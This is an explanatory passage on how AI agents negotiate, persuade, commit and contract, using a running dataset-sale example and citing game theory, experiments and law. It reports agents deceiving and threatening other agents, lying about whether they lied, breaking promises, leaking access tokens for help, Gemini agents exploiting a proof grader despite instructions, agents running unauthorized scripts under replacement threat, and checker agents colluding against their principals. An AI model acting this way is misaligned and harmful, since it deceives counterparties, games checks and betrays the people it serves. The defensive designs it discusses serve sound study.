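Suppose the seller's agent has looked at the raw files and knows how difficult they are to clean, on a scale from 0 to 1. The buyer's agent considers all values equally likely and wants an accurate estimate so it can set a sensible deadline. The seller's agent wants that estimate to be 0.1 too high, which would give it a little extra time. It doesn't want the estimate to be any higher, because the buyer might then abandon the project.

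The seller's agent can't credibly give an exact figure. If the buyer's agent believed exact figures, the seller's agent would report a difficulty of 0.6 when it saw 0.5. If the buyer's agent subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the seller's agent would report 0.7.

A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the seller's agent says only whether the difficulty is below or above some value t. The buyer's agent then takes the middle of the range as its estimate, which is t/2 or (1 + t)/2. For both statements to be honest, a seller that sees a difficulty of exactly t must be indifferent between them. Its ideal estimate, t + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

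t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 0.3.

If the seller says "below 0.3", the buyer estimates a difficulty of 0.15, and if it says "above 0.3", the buyer estimates 0.65. A seller that sees a difficulty of 0.2 would like the buyer to estimate 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the seller does better by honestly saying "below" than by lying. This one vague statement reduces the buyer's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031.

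If the sender wants the estimate to be higher by b, the boundary is

t = 1/2 − 2b.

When the bias b reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to 0, and at that bias or any larger one, nothing the sender says is informative. With a smaller bias, the sender can be more precise. At b = 0.05, it can credibly distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47.

Crawford and Sobel showed that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium reveals only the range that contains the true value. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds. There is also always an equilibrium without communication, because if the buyer's agent ignores every message, the seller's agent has no reason to say anything useful.

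Some of the most important claims in the dataset sale are less informative than this. A seller that wants payment in advance benefits from seeming careful, whether or not it plans to be. Careful and careless sellers will both say "I work carefully", so the buyer's agent learns nothing from the claim. But if the seller's agent asks which file format the buyer prefers, the buyer's agent can answer truthfully, because both sides want the buyer to get the right file.

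### When silence is evidence

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of research that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981. In their models, the receiver can verify whatever the sender reveals, so the sender can withhold information but can't lie.

Suppose each seller has a certified score between 0 and 1 on a standard cleaning test, all scores are equally likely, and buyers pay more for higher scores. If no seller showed its score, the buyer's agent would assume an average of 0.5. Sellers with scores above 0.5 would then show theirs, and the average among the silent ones would drop to 0.25. Those above 0.25 would then show theirs too, and so on until only the worst sellers stayed silent. The buyer's agent can therefore treat a missing score as a very bad one.

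This reasoning fails if some sellers have no score to show. Suppose half of them never took the test and the buyer's agent can't tell which half. Its best estimate for a seller that shows no score is then 0.41, so sellers who scored below that can withhold their scores and pass as untested. A marketplace can prevent this by requiring every seller to take the test. It should also publish the result of every attempt, because otherwise a seller can take the test ten times and show only its best result.

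*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies the case between lying freely and being unable to lie, in which a sender can lie but loses something by doing so. A seller's agent would be in this position under a contract that imposed fines for false statements.

### How easily language models change their minds

Language models often accept arguments that they should reject. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models on difficult multiple-choice questions, then put them through three rounds of argument. After sustained misleading persuasion, even the best model, GPT-4o, kept its correct answer in only 27% of cases. The first round had the largest effect. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer models also yield in negotiations.

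Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had pairs of agents agree on a meeting time for their users. They told one agent to get its preferred slot through persuasion, deception or threats (which they call coercion). They tested six influencing models on three targets: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Mini. When the influencing agent was told to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred slot in only 2.7% of runs.

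| Tactic | Preferred slot | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Threats | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Persuasion and threats got the influencing agent its preferred slot far more often than fair negotiation did, but many of these negotiations ended without agreement, usually when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target. In the persuasion runs, Sonnet typically offered a compromise slot, which the influencing agent rejected. The preferred slot is scored here as 1 point, an acceptable slot as 0.5, and a costly slot or no meeting as 0. On this scale, persuasion hardly changed the influencing agent's average score, while deception raised it by almost 0.3. Negotiations with threats were limited to eight turns instead of 12, which may have raised their failure rate.

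Smith and colleagues also studied agents that needed approval for a piece of work from another agent, the reviewer. Deception again had the largest effect, followed by persuasion. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the threat 80% of the time and said it was irrelevant to their decision 77% of the time. No reviewer gave a threat as its reason for approving. Reviewers that approved after a threat may have done so because of the arguments that came with it, though Smith and colleagues note that the arguments could also have let a reviewer give in without admitting it. Designers have to test for resistance to both threats and lies, because an agent that resists threats may still believe lies.

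In the approval tasks, agents told to persuade without making false claims still made at least one in 57% of conversations, compared with 3.5% when they had no instruction to persuade. The figures for persuasion therefore partly measure lying. When asked afterwards whether they had said anything they believed to be false, models told to deceive admitted it between 18% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 100% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time, so a buyer's agent can't rely on asking the seller's agent whether it has been honest.

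The experiment shows what models can do when told to influence others, not how often they do so on their own. But a seller can easily give its agent that instruction.

Different arguments work on different models. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) gave agents arguments for a controversial claim, then checked their opinions again after eight unrelated exchanges. Appeals to authority and evidence had the most lasting effect on its GPT and Mistral agents, while purely logical arguments and urgency had less. The Llama agents often changed their stance without any persuasive tactic, and adding one did not make the change more lasting. The effect of authority is the more worrying result for a buyer's agent, because a seller's agent can cite an expert or a standard that doesn't exist.

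*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that a model was more likely to accept a rebuttal when a user made it in conversation than when the model compared the two positions as a neutral judge. Rebuttals with longer reasoning were also more persuasive.

Stronger models seem to resist persuasion better, with some exceptions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models and those that reason step by step were harder to persuade. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, a small Llama model was easier to persuade than stronger models. But in Smith and colleagues' experiment with two agents sharing a research project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most effective persuaders. It was especially effective against a copy of itself, raising by more than 62 percentage points the share of runs in which the copy changed its research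 direction.

Strong models are also better at persuading. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models persuaded a small Llama model more successfully, particularly when they had three rounds to adapt. When the seller's agent is strong, a buyer with a weak agent is therefore disadvantaged both by its own agent's weakness and by the other agent's skill at persuasion.

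An agent can also be too hard to persuade. If the seller's agent correctly points out that half the addresses are in a country the buyer's agent overlooked, the buyer's agent should change its mind. A designer who tests only whether the agent resists false arguments may end up with one that also ignores true ones.

### Following the example of other agents

Agents can influence each other without arguing. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a way to exploit the program that graded the proofs, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and a quarter reported the cheating.

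The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real cyberattack in which agents reasoned that they should carry on because their peers had already started. The agents used the argument from common practice to persuade themselves. The foundation cautions that it is unclear how much their peers' example influenced them. Agents probably found the shared message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the example may have served mainly as an excuse.

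### Help in exchange for a secret

An offer of help can also be a problem if the agent has to give away something it shouldn't in return. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents shared secrets when other agents offered them help. To finish stalled tasks, some leaked tokens, which are codes that give access to an account or service.

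The models that gave up secret keys were cheap coding models, so more capable ones may behave differently. Udinmwen also reports that agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often when told they would be replaced if they failed.

Such offers can work because an agent may need another's help to complete its task. Suppose the buyer's agent can't open one of its raw files, and the seller's agent offers to fix this in return for the password to the whole storage account. The password belongs to the buyer and may be worth much more than the dataset, but the offer is easy to mistake for an ordinary exchange because agents trade favours all the time and accepting this one would let the buyer's agent finish its task.

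Even a modest leak rate is dangerous if other agents can keep asking. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of extracting the secret. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a social network with thousands of language-model agents over a month and found that agents violated privacy more in extended social interaction than in single-exchange tests. A short test before deployment may therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

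### Defences and their costs

#### Fix the decision rule before talking

Before a negotiation, an agent's designer or principal can specify which facts may change its decision and by how much. Suppose a buyer's agent will pay in advance only if it puts the probability that the seller works carefully at 0.8 or higher, and its current estimate is 0.7. The rule might allow a certified test result or a deposit to raise the estimate, but not the seller's assurances about quality, however many its agent sends.

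A rule like this can also exclude good arguments that nobody anticipated. The seller's agent may discover that half the comments in the dataset are in Finnish, so careful work will cost 85 instead of 60. A buyer's agent that refuses to consider this will lose a deal worth 15 to the two sides together. Unexpected arguments should therefore go to the principal, or to a fresh copy of the model that compares the two positions as a neutral judge. *Challenging the Evaluator* suggests that such a judge would be harder to sway than the agent in the conversation. But using a judge adds delay and expense, and the judge may share the agent's blind spots.

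#### Treat messages as claims

An agent should never treat a message from another agent as an instruction. The same principle appears in the logic developed by Kraus and her co-authors, where a message changes nothing until the receiver has evaluated it. To apply this, a separate program can convert each message into a form with fields for the price, the delivery date, claims about the work and any evidence. The buyer's agent sees only the form. If the seller writes "send the full customer list now", the form records that the seller has asked for the list.

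A form loses details that don't fit its fields, such as a hesitant answer about how the seller handles duplicates. The program that fills it in may itself be a language model, which the message can also mislead. So the form can't be the only protection. Mao and colleagues propose a defence for trading agents that combines strengthening the model's instructions with payment authorisation, checks on where tools come from, verified identities and safeguards for the market as a whole.

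#### Demand evidence that can be checked

The buyer's agent should ask for proof of any claim that would change the decision. Smith and colleagues found that agents reviewing code often accepted claims about how the code would be used, even though neither side could verify them, and then repeated them as fact. The agent should record which statements it has checked and which it has only heard, because an unchecked claim can look like an established fact once it appears in the agent's own summary.

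Checking a seller's claim is worthwhile only if the check costs less than the buyer expects to gain from it. Suppose a seller charges 80 for a job and claims to have special software for this kind of data. Careful work is worth 100 to the buyer, and careless work is worth nothing. The seller works carefully with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, so the buyer gains 10 on average from a true claim and loses 10 from a false one. If half of such claims are true, buying without a check gains nothing on average. With a perfect check, the buyer purchases only when the claim is true and gains 5 on average, so the buyer should pay no more than 5 for it. On a job ten times as large, the buyer could pay up to 50. Strict demands for evidence also exclude honest new sellers that don't yet have any.

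#### Keep secrets from the agent that negotiates

No argument, threat or offer can make an agent reveal something it doesn't know. The buyer can keep passwords, rival bids and customer records in a program separate from its agent, which releases only what the job requires. For example, if the seller needs the raw files, the program can give the seller access to a single folder until delivery. The buyer's agent never receives the account password, so it can't trade the password for help.

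The separate program must check each release request against fixed permissions, such as which folder belongs to which job. If it approved a release whenever the buyer's agent called it justified, the seller's agent would only have to persuade the buyer's agent to ask. Unusual requests will have to wait for a person, so if the seller's agent needs a second folder late on Friday to resolve a real problem with duplicates, the cleaning may stop until Monday.

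## Making agreements hold

A buyer's agent that resists bad arguments, keeps its secrets and negotiates a good price can still lose out if the other side breaks the deal. In 1985, Rosenschein and Genesereth assumed that something would compel agents to keep their deals, but they didn't say what.

A language-model agent's promise is unreliable by itself. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models publicly announced their moves before playing one-round games, and frontier models readily broke these promises when it served their interest. The study separates broken promises that benefited everyone from those that harmed the other players, because the two pose different risks. A promise in the dataset sale therefore needs to be backed by something outside the conversation.

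### Repeated dealings

The simplest backing for a promise is the prospect of more business. Suppose the buyer's agent prepays 80 for every job and never returns to a seller that has done one careless job. A careless seller gains 60 once. An honest one gains 20 now and 20 from each later deal. Let d be how much the next deal counts compared with this one, allowing for the chance that it never happens. Honest work is then worth

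20 + 20d + 20d² + … = 20 / (1 − d),

which is at least 60 when d is at least 2/3.

A temporary ban can be enough to deter carelessness, which gains the seller an extra 40. If d is 0.9, missing the next two deals costs the seller 34.2 and missing the next three costs it 48.8, so a three-deal ban is enough. Slow detection makes honesty harder to sustain. If faults show only after the buyer has prepaid for a second job, the seller can collect 60 twice, and d has to be at least 0.82.

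All of this assumes that the seller can't escape the ban by returning under a cheap new name.

A known last round also removes the incentive. If both agents know there will be exactly ten jobs, the seller has no future business to protect on the tenth. The buyer's agent foresees this and refuses to prepay for it. The seller then has no future business to protect on the ninth job either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. Cooperation can survive if neither side knows which job will be the last. But a seller that secretly plans to shut down next week does know, and the buyer's agent, unaware of the plan, will keep prepaying.

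*When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often language models broke their commitments over ten rounds when all the players ran on the same model. In a public goods game, where players choose whether to contribute to a common fund, the rate fell from 97% to 5% for GPT agents and from 100% to 8% for Claude agents. In a game where diners split a bill, GPT agents broke at least 90% of their commitments in every round. Whether repetition leads agents to keep their commitments can therefore depend on the game.

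### Escrow

Escrow works even if the agents never meet again. The buyer deposits 80 with a third party before the seller starts, and the third party releases it to the seller when an agreed condition is met. This protects the seller from a buyer who would keep the money, or demand a lower price once the seller has spent 60 on the work.

Escrow that releases payment on delivery still rewards careless work, so some systems add an evaluator. Mao and colleagues describe one in the Agent Commerce Protocol, built by the blockchain project Virtuals. Two agents negotiate and sign a record of the terms, then place the payment and the finished work in escrow. An evaluator agent compares the work with the terms, and the system releases the payment if the work meets them or returns it if not. ERC-8183, a standard proposed in March 2026, has the same three roles of client, provider and evaluator.

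The evaluator's honesty and skill now matter as much as the seller's. If the evaluator wrongly rejects careful work with probability e and the seller then gets nothing, the seller's expected profit from careful work is 80(1 − e) − 60. An honest seller will turn down the job if e is above 1/4. A dishonest seller earns 40 more from careless work that passes than from careful work, so it could offer the evaluator a bribe of up to 40.

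The contract also has to specify what happens if nobody responds. If the money goes back to the buyer unless the buyer confirms delivery, the buyer can stay silent and keep the data without paying. If the money goes to the seller after a deadline, the buyer's agent has to raise any objection before then.

Paying in stages reduces the amount at risk. The Machine Payments Protocol, written by Stripe and Tempo, lets a buyer open an account backed by escrow and sign a small voucher for each bit of service it receives. If the buyer released 8 for each tenth of the dataset, the seller would never have much more than 6 of unpaid work outstanding. Staged payment works better for services the buyer can judge at once, such as data lookups, than for cleaning whose faults show later.

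### Paying to leave a contract

A binding deal can become a bad one if a better offer comes along. Suppose the seller's agent has agreed to clean the dataset for 80, at a profit of 20, and is then offered another job with a profit of 50. It has time for only one. Keeping the contract would gain the two sides 40 in total, less than the 50 the seller would gain from the other job.

Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed leveled commitment contracts for such cases in the 1990s. The contract sets a penalty for each side, and either side can leave at any time by paying it, without giving a reason. If the seller leaves, the buyer loses its gain of 20, so a penalty of at least 20 fully compensates it. The seller gains 50 by leaving, before the penalty, so it does no worse than by staying if the penalty is at most 30. At a penalty of 25, each side ends up with 25 instead of 20.

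The agents could instead list the events that release them from the contract. But they would have to think of every event in advance, and the buyer's agent could not check whether the seller's other offer was real. A penalty avoids both problems because the seller pays it whatever the reason for backing out.

When the agents sign, they don't know what offers will come. A penalty of 20, exactly the buyer's loss, makes the seller leave only when the other job is worth more than 40, which is also when leaving increases the joint gain. With a penalty of 30, the seller would turn down a job worth 45. The buyer's loss may also change over time. Early on, the buyer may be able to hire a rival for 75 and lose nothing, but the day before its deadline it may have no alternative. The penalty can therefore start low and rise.

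Sandholm and Lesser recognised that self-interested agents would try to profit from the penalties. An agent that wants to leave may wait, hoping that the other will leave first and pay. Suppose both penalties are 25, the agents decide at the same moment, and the penalties cancel out if both leave. Let r be the probability that the buyer leaves. The seller with an offer of 50 then expects

- 25(1 − r) + 50r by leaving
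- 20(1 − r) + 75r by staying.

Staying is better if r is above 1/6. If both agents reason this way, they may stay in a contract that neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser showed that, even when agents wait like this, the option to leave can make both sides better off on average than a fully binding contract. The option can also make possible deals that neither side would otherwise risk. The penalty must be collectable, so the marketplace may need to hold it as a deposit.

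### Programs that read each other

Software agents can commit in a way that is hard for people, because one agent can show another the program that will make its decision. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studied games in which each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's text. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such short program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

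If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The players cooperate in a single round, without future dealings or a court.

The method also works when the players have different roles. In the dataset sale, both sides could submit the same text, with instructions for the buyer and the seller, and each copy would look up its role. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did all they could to punish it. These outcomes include a sale at any price from 60 to 100, so the agents still have to bargain over which text to submit.

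Comparing source code is a fragile way for a program to recognise a partner. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of two identical programs, which doesn't change how it behaves, makes them defect against each other. Running the opponent's code to see what it will do doesn't solve this, because the opponent would run the first program's code, which would run the opponent's again, without end.

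#### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed a program called FairBot that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. He showed that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

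If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The proof system can establish this conditional from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both do cooperate, so each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. The two programs don't need the same text or even the same programming language.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their PrudentBot requires a second proof, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but exploits the program that always cooperates. In the dataset sale, a seller's agent built this way would work carefully for wary buyers and cheat any buyer that always pays.

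A real program can't search for proofs forever. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that search only for proofs up to a set length, and check their results with the proof checker Lean. Two copies of such a program still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The harder obstacle for today's agents is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

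#### Cooperation by simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a way for a program to simulate its opponent without an endless loop. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 10%. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation has a 10% chance of being the last, so the chain stops after nine simulations on average. The last program cooperates, and each one before it copies that choice. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

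A buyer's program of this kind would still pay a careless seller one time in ten, losing 8 per job on average. However, it can cooperate with a program that it can run but not understand. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that simulating programs and proof-seeking ones can also cooperate with each other, so agents' builders don't all have to choose the same method.

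With three players, each simulation would start almost two more on average, and the process might never finish. Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, avoids that, but the program then can't always determine which player to punish. If player 2 defects in the simulation, it may be cheating or punishing player 3. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

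All these methods work only if the program that was read is the one that acts. A seller could show the buyer an honest program and then run a different one. The unsolved problems listed in *Conditional Recall* (2025) include code that others can't fully inspect and code that its owner changes after inspection.

#### Can language models read strategies?

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict.

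That accuracy may not be enough to justify prepaying. Suppose a model identifies careful and careless sellers' programs correctly 88% of the time. If half of all sellers are careful, a seller that passes the test is careful with probability 0.88, above the buyer's threshold of 0.8. If only a third are careful, the probability drops to 0.79. The strategies came from a public library that the models may have seen in training, and their writers weren't trying to fool a model reading them. Newer models probably read code better, but they can also write more misleading code.

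In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other and revised them over ten rounds. Agents instructed to deceive used feints and attempted exploitation more often, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. Programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first round. After that, agents mostly adapted to what the opponent had done. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which successful types spread. Either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in a game about collecting coins, agents told simply to maximise their score displaced both.

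Agents can also publish their strategies in ordinary prose. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. In his own tournament, Claude Opus 4.6 read pairs of written strategies and decided whether the first player would share a sum equally with the second or keep it all. The best of the nine strategies, which scored 59.1, was to share with any player that would share in return. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping everything came last with 40.4. Two other leading models agreed with at least 96% of Opus's decisions, so the result didn't depend much on which model read the strategies.

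The payoffs favoured conditional sharing because a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. A neutral model applied every strategy, so no player could publish a generous text and then act selfishly, as an agent that applies its own published strategy could.

#### When cooperation is collusion

Readable strategies can also help agents cooperate against their principals or customers. Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma when they were given more information about each other. This is undesirable in their application, where the players represent AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work and cooperation means covering up for each other. They suggest that designers should control how much such agents can learn about one another.

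Ordinary commerce has a similar problem. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work on sellers that promise to match any competitor's price. This promise removes the reason to undercut, so charging the monopoly price can become every seller's best strategy, even though the promise sounds good for customers. Marketplace operators who let a buyer's agent read sellers' pricing programs should therefore consider whether sellers can read one another's programs too.

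### Contracts and mediators

Agents that can't read each other's programs can agree on payments that change the game. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each player 1, and a player who defects on a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. If a contract makes the defector pay the cooperator 2.5 in that last case, both end up with 2.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, because it earns 3 instead of 2.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 instead of 1 against a defector.

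A mediator can change the agents' incentives without payments. Each agent may let the mediator choose for it. Under a public rule, the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. An agent never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and if both delegate, each gets 3 instead of the 1 it would get if both defected.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements with repetition and reputation. The researchers tested six models, paired or grouped in every combination, in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games where individual and common interests conflict. They told each model to maximise its own points. With no arrangement in place, the newer models nearly always defected, most often 100% of the time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated in about half of its decisions, and less in the public goods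 game.

The next table shows the agents' payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the payoffs after a simulated process in which better-scoring models replaced worse ones.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | not tested |
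| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not tested |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, every arrangement in the table except the first can support full cooperation, so the differences among those arrangements reflect how well the models used them. The margins of error for repetition and mediation overlap, as do those for the two kinds of reputation. The gap between reputation and contracts is much clearer. When partners changed every round, the models cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. A designer can't assume that language-model agents will reward a good reputation just because they can see it.

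The agents wrote the contracts and the mediators' rules themselves. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted, and the winning proposal applied if the agents accepted it. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Contracts did better than mediation in mixed groups, mainly because GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best move, but then picked a move at random so that it would stay unpredictable.

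Contracts didn't divide the gains evenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. An agent can average above 100% only if others earn less than they would under full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice. A buyer's agent can therefore sign a contract that secures careful work and still give away most of the gain.

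The game closest to the dataset sale was the trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. It was also among the hardest to write a contract for. Claude's proposals made cooperation a stable choice 83% of the time, while the other models' proposals did so only 50% to 67% of the time.

The experiment also made enforcement easy because everyone's moves were visible and the software carried out every payment. In the dataset sale, a contract could make a careless seller pay 50 and a buyer that withholds payment pay 90, which would make honesty the better choice for both. But somebody has to establish that the work was careless before the seller's penalty can take effect.

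An enforcer must also know exactly what the agents agreed to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies agents that negotiate their own contracts in forms ranging from natural language to code. Code can pay out automatically if a file arrives by Friday, but it can't easily decide whether two customers at one address are duplicates. Prose can cover that case, but someone has to interpret it. For the dataset sale, a sensible contract would put the price, deadline and penalties in code and the cleaning standard in prose, and name the person who settles disputes about that standard.

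### Who can cancel a promise

An agent may break an agreement because it wrongly believes the agreement no longer applies. Normally only the party owed something can release the other from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether language-model agents follow this rule in a simulated workplace chat. Larger models and those that reason before answering dropped their promises when anyone told them directly that they could. Smaller models made the opposite mistake and kept promises that the right person had cancelled. Nearly all the models also resumed a promise on a bystander's word.

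In the dataset sale, a competitor could write to the seller's agent that the buyer no longer needs the data by Friday. To guard against this, the seller can keep a list, outside the model, of each promise and the party it is owed to, and have ordinary code accept a cancellation only if that party has signed it.

### Who is legally bound

Courts can enforce agreements that no escrow or program covers, but they need a person or company to hold responsible. An AI agent can't own money or be sued, so courts look to whoever uses it.

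In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which takes effect only where a legislature enacts it. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because automated systems made it without a human reviewing each step. The parties can agree on who is treated, between them, as having taken an agent's action. If they haven't agreed, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions. So a buyer is responsible for its own agent's actions, and the company that built the language model does not become a party to the sale.

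Under the model law, the other side also can't rely on an agent's action if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that. Suppose the buyer's agent has a secret limit of 90 and agrees to pay 95 because of a bug. The seller has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the buyer will probably have to pay. If the agent agrees to 9,500 for the same job, the seller should realise that something is wrong. A seller that tricked the agent with hidden instructions would have an even weaker claim.

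National law mostly reaches similar results by adapting older rules. In the United States, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did. The Law Commission of England and Wales concluded in 2021 that contract law could accommodate contracts performed by code without new legislation. Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a refund. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

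Mistakes are harder to handle. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the exchange had broken its contract by reversing them. To decide whether the seller had exploited an obvious mistake, the majority asked what the programmer had known and intended. That test makes sense for a program that always does exactly what its code specifies. But a language-model agent's owner may have had no view about the offer in dispute, so courts will need another way to decide what that side knew.

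Legal responsibility is also worth little if enforcing it costs too much. *Conditional Recall* notes that contracts leave things out and are costly to enforce. A buyer won't sue over 80, and it can't sue a seller that it can't identify. The law can realistically back large contracts between known companies, but small deals between strangers depend more on escrow and deposits.

### What a signed payment mandate proves

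If a deal ends in a dispute, each side needs evidence of what it authorised. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, uses signed records called mandates. In the original design, a customer who is present signs the exact purchase and price, while a customer who wants the agent to buy something later signs a description of the task and its limits. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues classed the protocol as a proposal without a widely adopted implementation.

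A valid signature on a mandate, like one on an agent card, shows only that someone with the key approved the text. It doesn't show that the customer understood the text or that the seller did the work. A mandate for an exact purchase is strong evidence about the price, but one signed in advance leaves more room for argument. If the buyer authorised "a properly cleaned dataset for up to 90" and the agent bought one with duplicates still in it, the signature proves the limit of 90 but doesn't settle what "properly cleaned" meant.

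A mandate signed in advance can also reveal the buyer's limit to the seller's agent. The buyer should therefore show the full mandate only to the payment service and give the seller proof that the agreed price is within the limit.

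## Paying another agent to do work you cannot watch

A fine for careless work has no effect unless somebody detects the carelessness, and faults in the dataset don't show at delivery. The buyer therefore needs terms under which the seller's agent chooses to be careful without anyone watching.

### Willing bidders in the contract net

The Contract Net avoided this problem because its agents were built to help one another. Reid Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, gives the example of sensors and processors spread over a large area that together build a map of vehicle traffic. A processor that needs data acts as the manager and announces the task, stating who may bid, what a bid must contain and the deadline. Each sensor waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline, then bids by sending its position and a list of its equipment. The manager chooses bidders that cover its area,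 and they become its contractors.

The bids describe abilities and contain no price. If nobody bids, the manager can ask why, but a node can answer only that it is busy, is ineligible, or has ranked the task below others. It cannot answer that the job pays too little. A contractor either does a task or doesn't, so the manager doesn't need to monitor its effort.

### Kraus's incentive contracts

Kraus (1996), in *An overview of incentive contracting*, keeps the manager and contractor but gives them separate interests. The manager offers a reward that depends on what it can observe. The contractor accepts or declines, and if it accepts, it chooses its level of effort. The terms must leave the contractor at least as well off as it would be if it declined, and they must make it in the contractor's interest to choose the level of effort the manager wants. The manager picks the terms that meet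 both conditions and earn it the most profit.

#### When the result reveals the effort

If more effort always produces a better result, the manager can offer a reward for the result it wants and nothing for anything less. In Kraus's example, one company's robot hires another company's robot to collect rubbish. The contractor would need a reward of 2 for low effort, 3⅓ for medium and 10 for high. The manager asks for medium effort, because the extra rubbish from high effort isn't worth the much larger reward.

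If the buyer of the dataset could see faults at delivery, it would pay 80 for a clean file and nothing for a bad one. The seller would then earn 20 from careful work and lose 20 from careless work.

#### When luck affects the result

The results of a search don't reliably show how thorough it was, because they also depend on luck. Kraus describes a user who asks an information centre for documents. A thorough search costs the centre 20 and finds 100 documents nine times out of ten, but only 30 otherwise. The user values 100 documents at 75 and 30 documents at 50. The best contract pays the centre 27.5 for 100 documents and 2.5 for 30, so the user keeps 47.5 either way. The centre receives 25 on average, which covers the cost of the search and its fallback of 5.

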